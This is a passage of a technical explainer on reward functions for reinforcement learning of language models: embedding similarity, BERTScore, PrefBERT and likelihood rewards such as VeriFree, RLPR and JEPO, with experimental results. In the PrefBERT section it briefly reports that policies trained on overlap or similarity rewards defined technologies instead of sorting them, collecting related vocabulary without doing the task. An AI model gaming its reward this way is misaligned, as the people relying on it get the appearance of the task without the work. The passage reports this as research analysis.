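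The group tested the score mainly on machine translation, by comparing its averages for whole translation systems with people's ratings. For German into English, the correlation across 16 systems was 0.999, against 0.971 for BLEU. For Turkish into English, with only five systems, it was 0.499, against 0.657 for BLEU. Averaging over a system smooths out the score's mistakes on single sentences, but GRPO requires a correct ranking of several attempts at one passage, which is harder.

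### Why the scores bunch together

Cosines can range from −1 to 1, but in practice they occupy a much narrower band. Zhang and colleagues suggest this may be because encoders learn a geometry in which even unrelated sentences have somewhat similar embeddings. The band also varies between encoders. On SNLI, a standard set of sentence pairs, Adeola's encoder gave an average cosine of 0.30 to contradictory pairs and 0.52 to pairs in which one sentence follows from the other. After further training, it gave 0.80 and 0.89. A cosine of 0.8 therefore means little on its own. The band should be narrower still within a GRPO group, because one policy wrote all the attempts in response to the same prompt.

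The BERTScore paper makes scores easier to read by replacing each score *R* with (R − b)/(1 − b), where *b* is the average score of a million random sentence pairs. Unrelated text then scores near 0. Rescaling doesn't change any ranking. It also doesn't change GRPO's advantages, which depend only on the relative spacing of the scores.

A threshold does change them. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, use this reward, where *τ* is the similarity that the policy already reaches before reinforcement learning:

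$$R_{\text{sim}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s \le \tau \\ \dfrac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau} & \text{if } s > \tau \end{cases}$$

With a threshold of 0.87, four attempts with cosines of 0.92, 0.90, 0.88 and 0.86 receive rewards of 0.38, 0.23, 0.08 and 0, which widens their range from 0.06 to 0.38. The advantages change little, from +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 to +1.43, +0.39, −0.65 and −1.17. If similarity is the only reward, the wider range therefore has little effect, and the threshold mainly stops the policy from learning from differences among attempts that score below it.

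The spread of similarity scores matters much more when developers add similarity to another reward. Scores that span 0.06 would barely affect a total that also includes a format check worth 0 or 1. Stretching the scale gives similarity more weight in the total, but it also magnifies the encoder's errors by the same factor.

### A wrong fact in familiar words

Adeola tested the conflict between attempts A and B on a large scale. The test set, FOF-Bench, starts from 83,263 passages, including encyclopedia articles, scientific abstracts and short stories. A language model wrote two variants of each passage, a rewrite that kept every fact and a near-copy that altered one. The alterations included changing a magnesium surface to a beryllium surface, reversing a direction, and swapping a cause with its effect. On 8,327 test passages, the encoder placed the near-copy closer to the original than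 the faithful rewrite 99.58% of the time. The average cosine similarity to the original was 0.992 for the near-copies and 0.827 for the faithful rewrites.

Part of that gap comes from length. The rewrites averaged 574 words and the originals 116, and about a sixth of the rewrites exceeded the encoder's input limit. The near-copy led by an average of 0.119 in the quarter of the test set where the rewrites expanded the original least, compared with 0.217 in the quarter where they expanded it most. Even the first group included rewrites more than three times as long as the original, so the test doesn't measure how a paraphrase of equal length would score. It also covers only one small encoder, with 80 million parameters.

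Smaller checks on other encoders point the same way without such a large difference in length:

- *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) takes a long sentence about research grants and compares two edits, using an encoder called SONAR. Changing "may be" to "may very well be" gave a cosine of 0.96 with the original. Negating the sentence gave 0.98.
- *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) pairs answers that are nearly identical in phrasing but differ on the fact in question, such as who wrote a book. The encoder sentence-t5-large gave these pairs an average cosine of 0.91.
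- In *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (2025), an encoder called GTE rated the negation of a reference answer as very close to the answer itself.
- *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that most general-purpose encoders failed a simple example about polar bears, in which a negated sentence should have scored far lower than a paraphrase.

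Several of these are single examples chosen to illustrate the problem. *Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) provides a more systematic test. Its program converts a sentence into a graph of who did what to whom, makes one change to the graph, and turns it back into a sentence. For example, it can add a negation, replace a word with its opposite, or swap two roles so that "The snake bites the tiger" becomes "The tiger bites the snake". Two annotators checked 200 of the resulting pairs and agreed that the meaning had changed in at least 98% of them. Tests like this can measure an encoder's trouble with negation and with roles separately, which a single average over mixed errors can't do.

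A text's vector often contains information about a reversal in meaning, but cosine similarity reflects it poorly. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) examines the text encoders of models that match captions to images. Adding "not" shifted a text's vector by about 31% of its length, in a fairly consistent direction across concepts, but the shift did not lead to correct answers when similarity scores were used. Adeola's SNLI results are consistent with this. A simple classifier given both vectors and their difference could tell a contradiction from a valid inference 87% of the time. Contradictions also had lower cosine similarity on average than valid inferences, but people wrote those contradictions freely, so they tend to differ from the first sentence in wording as well as in truth.

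Retraining the encoder helps only partly. Adeola trained it to place each faithful rewrite above the matching false near-copy, which raised its success rate from 0.42% to 29.37%, so it still preferred the near-copy most of the time. It also became worse at other tasks. The correlation between its similarity scores and experts' ratings of whether summaries were consistent with their sources fell from 0.21 to 0.02, probably because the new training penalises the omissions that any summary has to make.

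Attempt B, with its two reversed verbs, has the same form as these near-copies. Nobody has published scores for the drug-trial sentences, but the pattern suggests that many encoders would rank B above A. BERTScore has the same problem, although it compares individual tokens. If context left the vectors of the shared words unchanged, eight of B's ten tokens would match perfectly, and its F1 would be about 0.8 even if the two verbs matched nothing at all. "Raised" is probably a close match for "lowered", since the two words appear in similar contexts. Giving rare words more weight would increase the verbs' effect on the score, but it wouldn't make them a worse match. Context does help somewhat. Zhang and colleagues found BERTScore more robust than other scores on PAWS, a set of sentence pairs that share most of their words but often differ in meaning.

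Embeddings should clearly improve on ROUGE-L in ranking A above C. A has a counterpart for nearly every important word, while C, the vague attempt, has nothing close in meaning to "widened" or "arteries". This could help a good deal with a policy whose attempts differ mostly in how much they cover. The risk of missing an error is greatest for long passages that hinge on one name, number or direction, since a single wrong word among a hundred barely changes the vector.

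### Learning Tibetan from similarity

The best evidence for an embedding reward comes from the study that uses the threshold formula. Zhang and colleagues wanted to improve Qwen3-4B's Tibetan, which was weak, without damaging its Chinese. The two tasks were translating between Tibetan and Chinese and writing headlines for Tibetan news articles. For the reward, they took an encoder with some ability in Tibetan, trained it further on pairs of Chinese and Tibetan sentences, and then froze it.

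Reinforcement learning needs a policy that can already produce something worth scoring, so training began with a short round of SFT on 5,000 examples. GRPO followed on about 90,000 further translation examples or 15,000 headline examples, with eight attempts per prompt. The reward was 1.5 times the rescaled similarity, plus 1 if the attempt was entirely in the right language. The encoder handles both Tibetan and Chinese, so it can give a high score to a half-translated sentence. Without the language check, the policy often mixed the two languages.

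For comparison, they gave another copy of the model full SFT on all the same data. The "overlap" column below shows BLEU for translation and ROUGE-L for headlines. The Chinese column shows an average score on a reading-comprehension test. The last column shows the results when GPT-5.2 compared the GRPO and full SFT outputs in pairs. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Task and training | Overlap | Similarity | Chinese | Judge's preference |
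|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, short SFT | 0.395 | 0.559 | – | – |
| Translation, GRPO | 0.452 | 0.716 | 47.0 | 33.5% |
| Translation, full SFT | 0.601 | 0.828 | 41.8 | 59.2% |
| Headlines, short SFT | 0.220 | 0.577 | – | – |
| Headlines, GRPO | 0.253 | 0.640 | 45.1 | 51.2% |
| Headlines, full SFT | 0.310 | 0.650 | 44.2 | 35.1% |

The model clearly learned something from the embedding reward, since even BLEU and ROUGE-L rose, which the reward didn't target. But full SFT scored higher on embedding similarity itself, by a wide margin in translation, although only GRPO trained on it directly. GPT-5.2 also preferred the SFT version in translation. The reward worked best on headlines, where many different ones can suit the same article. There the judge preferred the GRPO version by 16 points, even though it matched the original headlines less closely. The judge's prompt contained the article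 and the two candidates but not the original headline, so this preference doesn't depend on the encoder.

After translation training, GRPO also preserved more of the model's Chinese than SFT did, by about five points. The group credits the reward and the constrained updates of reinforcement learning. A simpler explanation may be that SFT used a learning rate 40 times higher and made three passes through the data instead of one. However, the two final models' predictions on Chinese text had moved about equally far from the original model's on average, which is evidence against that explanation. The natural control would be SFT at a lower learning rate, which the group doesn't report. After headline training, the difference in Chinese was under one point.

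The similarity-trained model had a smaller advantage in a transfer test. The group trained each of the two translation models on just 1,000 headline examples. The similarity-trained model then scored 0.569 on similarity, against 0.546 for the SFT model, while their ROUGE-L scores were almost equal (0.192 and 0.194). Because similarity had also been its reward in the earlier training, this is only slight evidence of a better grasp of Tibetan.

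The group's comparison of rewards has the same problem. With the language check in place, the translation policy trained on similarity reached a final similarity of 0.716, compared with 0.638 for the one trained on BLEU and 0.618 for the one trained on both. A policy trained on similarity would be expected to score highest on that measure. The group doesn't report GPT-5.2's preferences between these versions, so the result can't show that the embedding reward produced better translations than BLEU did.

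### An encoder trained on people's ratings

PrefBERT, which Li and colleagues at Maryland built for their experiments with open-ended questions, joins the reference and the attempt into one input instead of turning them into separate vectors and comparing those afterwards. The encoder processes both texts together, so its representation of "raised" in one can depend on "lowered" in the other. A final layer converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. The group trained this 150-million-parameter model on 19,000 examples in which an answer already had a quality rating from 1 to 5.

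They then used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models on three sets of questions and instructions, with ROUGE-L, BERTScore or PrefBERT as the reward. The table shows average ratings on a scale of 1 to 5. The human ratings come from the small panel of co-authors described earlier and cover only the 3B models.

| Training | GPT-4, 1.5B model | GPT-4, 3B model | People, 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.21 | 3.59 | 3.21 |
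| SFT | 2.57 | 2.59 | 1.93 |
| GRPO, ROUGE-L | 2.62 | 3.37 | 3.31 |
| GRPO, BERTScore | 2.47 | 3.49 | 3.23 |
| GRPO, PrefBERT | 3.74 | 3.98 | 3.36 |

As a reward, BERTScore did no better than word overlap. GPT-4 rated the policies trained on it slightly above those trained on ROUGE-L for the larger model and slightly below for the smaller one, and rated both worse than before training. Human raters saw almost no change from either reward. Similarly, BERTScore and BLEU tied in Chang and colleagues' instruction-following experiments. When asked to sort a list of AI technologies into categories, the policies trained on ROUGE-L and BERTScore tended to define each technology instead, which produces plenty of related vocabulary without doing the task.

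PrefBERT's advantage is clear in GPT-4's ratings but harder to measure in people's. The paper gives PrefBERT an average human rating of 3.36, which is lower than its rating on any of the three datasets (3.5 to 3.6), so at least one of those figures must be wrong. The share of answers that people rated 4 or higher rose from 38% before training to 51% with PrefBERT, and to about 42% with each of the other two rewards.

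The group attributes the weakness of ROUGE-L and BERTScore partly to their flat reward curves. Over training, the average reward rose by 0.05 for ROUGE-L and 0.25 for BERTScore. The ROUGE-L gain is small, but the BERTScore gain may not be, since BERTScore normally occupies a narrow band. Small reward differences alone also don't weaken GRPO's updates. A simpler explanation is that the policy did move closer to the references, but the references weren't very good. Many were casual Reddit answers or came from an older language model, and SFT on the same references did even more damage.

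That also limits how far the trial's result applies to withheld text. GPT-4 and the human raters judged whether an answer was accurate, relevant and clear, and PrefBERT had learned from ratings of much the same kind. BERTScore measures only closeness to the reference. PrefBERT should therefore have an advantage when answers are judged on quality, but the result might differ if they were judged on how much of a particular passage the policy had recovered. Presentation may also have helped PrefBERT. Its policy used Markdown formatting in 81% of its answers, up from 29% before training, and the annotators often remarked that its output was easier to read.

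### Recovering a text from a model's activations

Interpretability research offers a closer match to reconstruction. When a language model reads a text, it produces internal vectors called activations. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) trained a second model, the inverter, to write out the original text from a single activation, taken from the text's last token. The inverter's output was scored against the original, which was up to 64 tokens long. The inverter works from a vector rather than a passage with a gap in it, but the scoring problem is the same.

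The group first fine-tuned the inverter with supervision on the original texts, then compared several rewards. For the *gist* reward, a language model answers a question about the text's main point using only the inverter's attempt, and a judge scores the answer against the original. The *detail* reward works the same way, but the question is about something more specific. A third reward was BERTScore, rescaled so that the 5th percentile of their training scores became 0 and the 95th became 1.

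They used direct preference optimization (DPO) instead of GRPO. The inverter wrote eight attempts for each activation, and they trained it to make a high-scoring attempt more probable relative to a low-scoring one. This kind of DPO uses the reward only to choose the pair and ignores the attempts in between, so the results may not carry over exactly to GRPO. The table shows scores on 1,560 new texts after one round of training.

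| Training | BERTScore | Gist | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.424 | 0.254 | 0.335 |
| DPO, BERTScore | 0.423 | 0.247 | 0.332 |
| DPO, gist | 0.348 | 0.363 | 0.422 |
| DPO, detail | 0.364 | 0.324 | 0.405 |

Training on BERTScore barely changed any of the scores, even BERTScore itself, so the trial doesn't show what happens when a policy succeeds in raising it. Gist and detail fell slightly, but too little to count as harm. Gist fell by 0.007, while the gist gain in the group's repeated runs with a mixed reward had a standard deviation of 0.010 between random seeds. SFT had already trained the inverter to predict the exact words of the original, which may have left little for a similarity reward to add. A reward that counted only matching names and numbers also left gist and detail almost unchanged, at 0.249 and 0.338.

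In the last two rows of the table, both judge-based rewards raised gist and detail while BERTScore fell sharply. Anyone using BERTScore to choose among these four inverters would have picked one of the two that recovered the least content. Evidently, answers to questions about a text can improve while token-level similarity to it falls.

The same model, Qwen3-32B, supplied the gist and detail rewards and graded the final test. This is a serious confound, because some of the gain could come from learning what that model scores highly. Its grades agreed closely with those of GPT-4.1-mini on a sample of 2,000 answers (rank correlation 0.88), but such agreement can weaken once a policy trains against one of the judges. Gist also improved in a further test, which used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, unfamiliar texts, and a larger inverter trained for four rounds on a mixture of gist, detail and matching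 names and numbers. The inverter's score for identifying what a harmful request was for rose from 0.64 to 0.77, and its score for stating a patient's main complaint rose from 0.38 to 0.51. However, simple rule-based checks showed that it became less accurate on particular facts. It gave the right age for 27% of patients, down from 49%, and the right sex for 70%, down from 96%.

Together with the PrefBERT experiments, this is fair evidence that plain embedding similarity is a weak reward for open-ended text, but much weaker evidence about why. None of these trials counted how often a policy learned to write near-copies with a reversed claim. That failure is the easiest to demonstrate in an encoder, but it may not be what limited the policies. Similarity scores that don't usefully distinguish among eight fluent attempts on the same topic would explain the results equally well.

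### Adding similarity to other rewards

Developers often combine several scores, hoping each will cover the others' weaknesses. In *EAPO*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on Chinese medical questions with a weighted sum of four rewards: a format check, ROUGE-L, a judge's rating of the policy's reasoning, and the score of a reranker, a search model that rates how relevant one text is to another. They never removed the rewards one at a time, so their results can't show what any of them contributes.

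Their results show how far such scores can diverge. The group kept the rewards fixed and changed which attempts the policy learned from. On one dataset, learning only from above-average attempts gave the highest judge score, 0.783, and the lowest reranker and ROUGE-L scores, 0.688 and 0.147. Learning only from below-average attempts, by making them less probable, reversed the order, with a judge score of 0.544, a reranker score of 0.792 and a ROUGE-L score of 0.194. The reranker score, which is meant to capture meaning, rose with word overlap while the judge score fell. On the group's other dataset, the reranker scores for all three versions were between 0.94 and 0.98, too narrow a range to tell much about which was better.

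*Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few papers to show what happens when similarity counts for more. The policy is given a film clip and writes a character's next line. One reward uses BERTScore to compare that line with the one in the dataset, and three others cover format, accurate description of the scene, and useful reasoning. The researchers convert each reward to advantages within a group of attempts before adding them, so BERTScore's narrow range doesn't reduce its influence.

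With all four weights at 1.0, a judge model gave the policy 74.1 out of 100 for its use of visual evidence and 70.5 for staying in character. Raising only BERTScore's weight to 1.2 lowered these scores to 71.4 and 67.3. The average of the judge's three measures was then 70.3, slightly above the model's 69.2 before training. The group argues that too much weight on the final line encourages surface matching at the expense of observation and reasoning. But each setting had only one run, and three points is a surprisingly large drop for such a small change in weight, so some of it may be chance. The group also didn't train a policy without BERTScore, which would have shown whether it helped at a weight of 1.0.

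## How can the model's own probability of the withheld text be its reward?

A likelihood reward grades the policy's chain of thought, whereas overlap scores and embedding similarity grade its attempt at the withheld text. If a chain of thought about the drug trial leads the policy to assign more probability to sentences about wider arteries and lower blood pressure, the probability of the actual sentence should rise too, and training then reinforces that chain of thought.

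### Grading the reasoning

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, call their version VeriFree, because it needs no verifier (a program or model that checks answers). For each prompt, training works like this:

1. The policy writes a chain of thought.
2. The program discards the answer that follows, or stops the policy before it writes one.
3. The program inserts the withheld text where the answer would have gone.
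4. The policy processes the whole sequence once, and the program reads off the probability it gives to each token of the withheld text.

The last step is fairly fast, because a language model can process existing text all at once but has to write new text one token at a time. The model calculates each token's probability given the earlier tokens of the withheld text. For the fourth token, that means the first three, even if the policy would never have written them.

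Inserting the withheld text can cause an error. A tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens) may merge the last character of the marker that opens the answer with whatever comes next. The marker may then be divided differently before the withheld text than before the policy's own answer, so the scored sequence isn't quite the one the policy produced. Zhou and colleagues avoided this by ending the chain of thought one character early, just before the marker's closing bracket. Training was unstable when they cut at the full marker instead.

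The policy can't copy the withheld text into its reasoning, because the text comes only after the reasoning. The reward compares the chains of thought that might have led to A, B and C, the three attempts at the drug-trial sentence, rather than the attempts themselves. A policy that would have written A, the paraphrase, can still earn a high reward if its reasoning also makes the original sentence probable.

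### From token probabilities to one number

Let *x* be the prompt, *z* the chain of thought and *y\** the withheld text, which has *n* tokens. The policy π gives the token at position *t* the probability

$$p_t = \pi(y^*_t \mid x, z, y^*_{<t})$$

The *probability reward*, which VeriFree uses, multiplies the token probabilities to get π(y\* | x, z), the probability of the whole text. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) takes their mean instead. The *log-probability reward* sums their logarithms, and a per-token version divides that sum by the number of tokens, *n*. The table shows all four rewards for a three-token text. After reasoning 1, the tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01. After reasoning 2, each has a probability of 0.5.

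| Reward | Formula | Reasoning 1 | Reasoning 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | $\prod_t p_t$ | 0.0081 | 0.125 |
| Mean token probability | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_t p_t$ | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Log-probability | $\sum_t \log p_t$ | −4.8 | −2.1 |
| Log-probability per token | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_t \log p_t$ | −1.6 | −0.7 |

The mean gives reasoning 1 the higher reward, and the other three formulas give it to reasoning 2. If these were the only two outputs in a GRPO group, the one with the higher reward would get an advantage of +1 and the other −1, so switching from the mean to any of the other formulas would reverse the update.

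Yu and colleagues chose the mean of the token probabilities over their product because a single token can change the product greatly. In their example, one chain of thought gives the tokens probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, and another gives them 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9. The second product is five times the first, while the means are 0.54 and 0.55. If the first token is just an unexpected synonym, the two chains should get similar rewards, as they do with the mean. Longer texts are more likely to contain at least one such token.

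A good reward would penalize the policy for giving a token low probability when the cause is faulty reasoning, but not when it is a difference in style. Suppose the original text says that a drug "lowered" blood pressure. A policy that has correctly worked out the drug's effect might still give "lowered" a low probability because it would have written "reduced". The probability would also be low if the policy had wrongly concluded that blood pressure went up, and in that case the reward should penalize it.

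The mistake may not lower the probabilities of the later tokens, because the policy predicts them with the correct word already in place. Once "lowered" has appeared, even a policy that had put most of its probability on "raised" may give "widened" a fairly high probability. Suppose each of the sentence's ten words is one token, and the backwards reasoning gives 0.01 to "lowered" and 0.8 to each of the others, while correct but hesitant reasoning gives 0.7 to every token. The mean is slightly higher for the backwards reasoning, at 0.72 against 0.70. The product is about 20 times higher for the correct reasoning, at 0.028 against 0.0013.

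Synonyms may also do less damage to the product and the log-probability than Yu and colleagues' example suggests, since GRPO compares chains of thought about the same passage. If "lowered" is equally unlikely after all of them, it shrinks every product by the same factor and every log-probability by the same amount, and the advantages don't change. But a chain of thought that happens to contain "lowered" will probably make the word more likely in the next sentence, so it can earn credit for wording. Every likelihood reward has this weakness, although the mean limits how much any one word can matter.

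### What the gradient changes

Training tries to raise the expected reward. For the probability reward, this is a sum over all the chains of thought that the policy could write:

$$J = \sum_z \pi(z \mid x) \, \pi(y^* \mid x, z)$$

A change to the policy's parameters affects both factors. Applying the product rule, and using the fact that the gradient of π equals π times the gradient of log π, gives

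$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_z \Big[ \pi(y^* \mid x, z) \, \big( \nabla \log \pi(z \mid x) + \nabla \log \pi(y^* \mid x, z) \big) \Big]$$

The first term inside the round brackets is ordinary reinforcement learning on the reasoning, which makes a chain of thought more probable in proportion to its reward. The second term is SFT on the withheld text, weighted by the reward, with the chain of thought added to the context.

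The same steps for the log-probability reward give

$$\nabla J_{\log} = \mathbb{E}_z \Big[ \log \pi(y^* \mid x, z) \, \nabla \log \pi(z \mid x) + \nabla \log \pi(y^* \mid x, z) \Big]$$

Here the SFT term always has a weight of one, however bad the reasoning. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the policy's reasoning arrives at 7 apples when the correct answer is 6, and the SFT term still trains it to write 6. They suspect that this teaches the policy to disconnect its answers from its reasoning, but they didn't test this separately. With the probability reward, the SFT term has very little weight when the chain of thought makes the right answer very unlikely. The drawback is that the policy gets almost no direct help with the passages it finds hardest.

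*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes the weight of the SFT term adjustable. Weights between 0 and 0.01 tended to work for short mathematical answers, while longer texts needed about 1.

Because of the SFT term, a policy trained this way learns some of the original wording directly, as it would under plain SFT, so a rising reward doesn't prove that its reasoning has improved. RLPR has no SFT term. Its policy writes its own answer, and the reward applies to every token the policy wrote, including that answer. If good reasoning leads to a badly worded or even wrong answer, RLPR therefore reinforces that answer too.

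### The same goal as exact matching, with less noise

Suppose the policy did write an attempt *y* after its reasoning, and earned 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else. Its expected reward would be

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x, z) \, \mathbb{1}[y = y^*] = \pi(y^* \mid x, z)$$

VeriFree rewards each chain of thought with the probability that the policy assigns to the withheld text after it. This probability equals the average exact-match score the policy would get over endless attempts at the text after that chain of thought.

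The benefit is less noise. Say one chain of thought gives the withheld text a probability of 0.10 and another gives it 0.02. With one attempt after each, both would fail 88% of the time and the policy would learn nothing from the comparison. The probability reward separates them every time. Zhou and colleagues prove the general result with the law of total variance. If *G* is the gradient estimated from one sample, then

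$$\text{Var}(G_{\text{match}}) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\text{Var}_y(G_{\text{match}} \mid z)\big] + \text{Var}_z(G_{\text{prob}})$$

The middle term is the noise from sampling an attempt. It can't be negative, so exact matching is always at least as noisy. Tang and colleagues prove the same thing when training compares each reward with the average of the others in its group.

Reducing the noise doesn't change what the reward favours. Exact matching gives no reward to an accurate paraphrase, and the probability reward has the same target. Fully maximising either the probability or the log-probability would lead the policy to put all its probability on the original wording. Zhou and colleagues tested how much this matters for mathematics by adding several equivalent correct forms of each answer to the training data, which improved the results slightly. It may matter more for prose, because a sentence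 can be rephrased in far more ways than a number.

### Log-probabilities and JEPO

For any one passage, the probability and log-probability rewards rank the chains of thought in the same order but with different gaps between their scores, so GRPO computes different advantages. Tang and colleagues propose a third option, JEPO (Jensen's evidence lower bound policy optimization), which scores a group of chains together.

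They start from the probability that the policy produces the withheld text, averaged over every chain of thought it might write, and want to raise the logarithm of that average. The log-probability reward instead raises the average of the logarithms, which by Jensen's inequality can't be larger and is often much smaller. If two equally likely chains give the text probabilities of 0.5 and 0.0005, the logarithm of the average is −1.4, while the average of the logarithms is −4.1. The bad chain lowers the second figure this much even though the other chain produces the text half the time.

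JEPO narrows the gap by averaging over a group of *G* chains before taking the logarithm. Each chain's advantage is the amount by which including it changes the group's score:

$$A_i = \log \frac{1}{G} \sum_{j=1}^{G} \pi(y^* \mid x, z_j) \; - \; \log \frac{1}{G-1} \sum_{j \neq i} \pi(y^* \mid x, z_j)$$

The table compares the three methods on an invented group of four. The JEPO column shows values before a final step that divides them by their standard deviation and limits them to between −1 and 1.

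| Probability of the withheld text | Probability reward, GRPO | Log-probability reward, GRPO | JEPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +1.72 | +1.34 | +2.02 |
| 0.05 | −0.42 | +0.45 | −0.19 |
| 0.005 | −0.64 | −0.45 | −0.28 |
| 0.0005 | −0.66 | −1.34 | −0.29 |

The probability reward and JEPO reinforce only the best chain and treat the other three as similar failures. The log-probability reward also reinforces the second chain, which makes the withheld text 100 times as likely as the last chain does. JEPO's values depend only on the ratios between the probabilities, so they would be the same if all four probabilities were a million times smaller. VeriFree's updates would then shrink to almost nothing, because it subtracts the average of the other rewards without dividing by the standard deviation. Kwiatkowski and colleagues point out that the probability and log-probability rewards therefore behave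 most differently when the withheld text is very improbable, as any long passage is.

Dividing the log-probability by the text's length makes no difference to GRPO, because GRPO rescales rewards within each group and every chain in a group is scored on the same text. In methods that don't rescale the rewards, it gives long passages less weight. In JEPO, it does more than rescale, because the formula averages before taking the logarithm. Tang and colleagues advise against length normalisation because they found that JEPO did poorly with it on mathematical proofs.

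The first test of JEPO used MATH, a set of competition problems with short answers, with Llama 3.1 models and groups of four chains. The comparison method trained the same models by reinforcement learning, using a program that recognises equivalent mathematical expressions. That method scored higher on the training problems, but JEPO did about as well on new ones. JEPO also beat the version that scores each chain alone.

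### VeriFree and RLPR against trained verifiers

These methods are alternatives to verifiers, so the most useful comparisons train the same model both ways. Zhou and colleagues started from about 61,000 questions in many subjects, keeping only those whose reference answers had fewer than seven tokens. They trained three sizes of Qwen3 base model twice, once with VeriFree and once with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that judged whether the policy's answer was equivalent to the reference. MMLU-Pro and GPQA are multiple-choice tests of advanced knowledge and reasoning.

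| Model and test | Before training | Verifier | VeriFree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, MMLU-Pro | 33.3 | 47.0 | 46.9 |
| 4B, MMLU-Pro | 47.2 | 63.0 | 63.5 |
| 8B, MMLU-Pro | 59.8 | 65.9 | 67.2 |
| 1.7B, GPQA | 17.7 | 36.4 | 30.3 |
| 4B, GPQA | 24.7 | 44.4 | 42.4 |
| 8B, GPQA | 38.9 | 43.9 | 44.4 |

VeriFree roughly matched the verifier, doing slightly better with the largest model and clearly worse on GPQA with the smallest. The mathematics results were less consistent. The 8B VeriFree model scored 50.2 on a set of olympiad problems, against 41.8 for the verifier version. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, it scored 30.5, against 39.0 for the verifier version and 38.2 before any training.

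Zhou and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.82 during training between accuracy on MMLU-Pro and the average probability of the reference answers. They conclude that this probability is a good measure of reasoning ability. But both rise during training, which would produce a high correlation even if the two were only weakly related.

RLPR adds two steps to the mean token probability. The first subtracts a baseline, the mean probability of the reference answer without any chain of thought, and sets negative results to zero. As with the similarity threshold in the Tibetan study, only the cut-off affects GRPO's advantages, by giving every chain that does worse than no reasoning the same reward. The second step drops questions on which the rewards barely vary, using a threshold that follows the recent average spread.

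Yu and colleagues trained on about 77,000 non-mathematical questions, without a limit on answer length. The table shows averages over seven tests, three of them mathematical.

| Training | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9 | 35.6 | 40.9 |
| Rule-based answer check | 25.3 | 38.5 | 52.6 |
| General Reasoner (1.5B verifier) | – | – | 52.0 |
| VeriFree | – | – | 49.4 |
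| RLPR | 26.0 | 42.3 | 53.6 |

RLPR scores highest for all three models, though its lead over simple rules is only about one point on two of them. Rules that handle numbers well often reject correct answers written as phrases, which probably explains some of RLPR's advantage. When training used a separate set of mathematical data, adding RLPR's reward to the rules raised one test score from 44.8 to 48.8 and lowered another from 50.0 to 49.0.

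The group also tested the reward directly. People marked eight responses to each of 50 general and 50 mathematical questions as right or wrong, and the group measured how often each score ranked a right response above a wrong one. Chance would give 0.5. On the general questions, the rules scored 0.61 and the trained verifier 0.69. Mean token probability beat the verifier by at least 20% there and by at least 2% on mathematics, even when the probabilities came from a model with only half a billion parameters. So on short answers, a model's probabilities contain a good deal of information about whether the reasoning was right.

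RLPR's scores depend much more on its reward formula than on its baseline or its filter for uninformative questions. Removing the baseline lowered scores on two tests by 2.7 and 2.4 points, and removing the filter lowered them by 2.9 and 1.4. Replacing the mean token probability with the likelihood of the whole answer, which is the product of those probabilities, lowered them by about 22 points, to 33.5 and 34.2. That is worse than the untrained model, which scored 41.4 and 37.6. Yu and colleagues attribute the drop to longer reference answers, in which a single improbable token can make the product very small. VeriFree excludes such answers, and the same Qwen model scored 47.6 and 49.0 when Yu's group trained it with that method.

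These results come from questions with definite, usually short answers. In a comparison by Jiang and colleagues on open-ended instructions, RLPR barely beat SFT.

### Using probabilities to score a written attempt

The methods so far score reasoning by how probable it makes the withheld text, regardless of what the policy would have written next. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (Xiao, Xu and Cao, 2026) uses the same probabilities to score an actual attempt. The method measures how probable the withheld text is under the chains of thought that could have led to the attempt. The attempt earns a high reward if both texts follow naturally from the same reasoning.

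With *M* sampled chains of thought, the reward for attempt *y* is a weighted average of the probabilities of the withheld text. Each chain counts in proportion to how likely it makes the attempt:

$$R(y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{M} \pi(y \mid x, z_j) \, \pi(y^* \mid x, z_j)}{\sum_{j=1}^{M} \pi(y \mid x, z_j)}$$

One of their training questions is "Is quantum physics deterministic?", with "No" as the reference answer. Suppose the policy writes three chains of thought, and the third reaches the wrong conclusion. The rewards below use invented probabilities.

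| | "No" | "Quantum physics is not deterministic" | "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability after chain 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| Probability after chain 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Probability after chain 3 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.7 |
| Reward | 0.545 | 0.565 | 0.035 |

The full sentence shares no word with "No", so overlap scores and exact matching would give it zero, yet it receives a slightly higher reward than an exact copy. Xiao and colleagues prove that the reward, averaged over everything the policy might write, still equals the rate of exact matches, but it spreads the credit over equivalent answers.

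However, the reward depends on how likely the policy finds the correct text. In another of their examples, the correct count is 14. An answer of 14 received a reward of 0.752, 13 received 0.313, and 94 received almost nothing. The answer 13 scored because reasoning that often led to it also left 14 fairly likely. Xiao and colleagues attribute its score to being numerically close to 14, but the formula doesn't measure numerical distance. By the same logic, a policy might assign similar probabilities to attempt B and the original sentence if its reasoning hadn't established whether the drug raised or lowered blood pressure. B would then receive a substantial reward. The two probabilities should diverge as the policy becomes more certain of the facts.

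The formula also loses most of its tolerance for paraphrase when attempts are long. Another chain of thought is very unlikely to lead to the same 30 words, so nearly all the weight falls on the chain that produced them, and the formula reduces to the probability reward for that one chain. This matters less in question answering and mathematics, the tasks Xiao and colleagues trained on.

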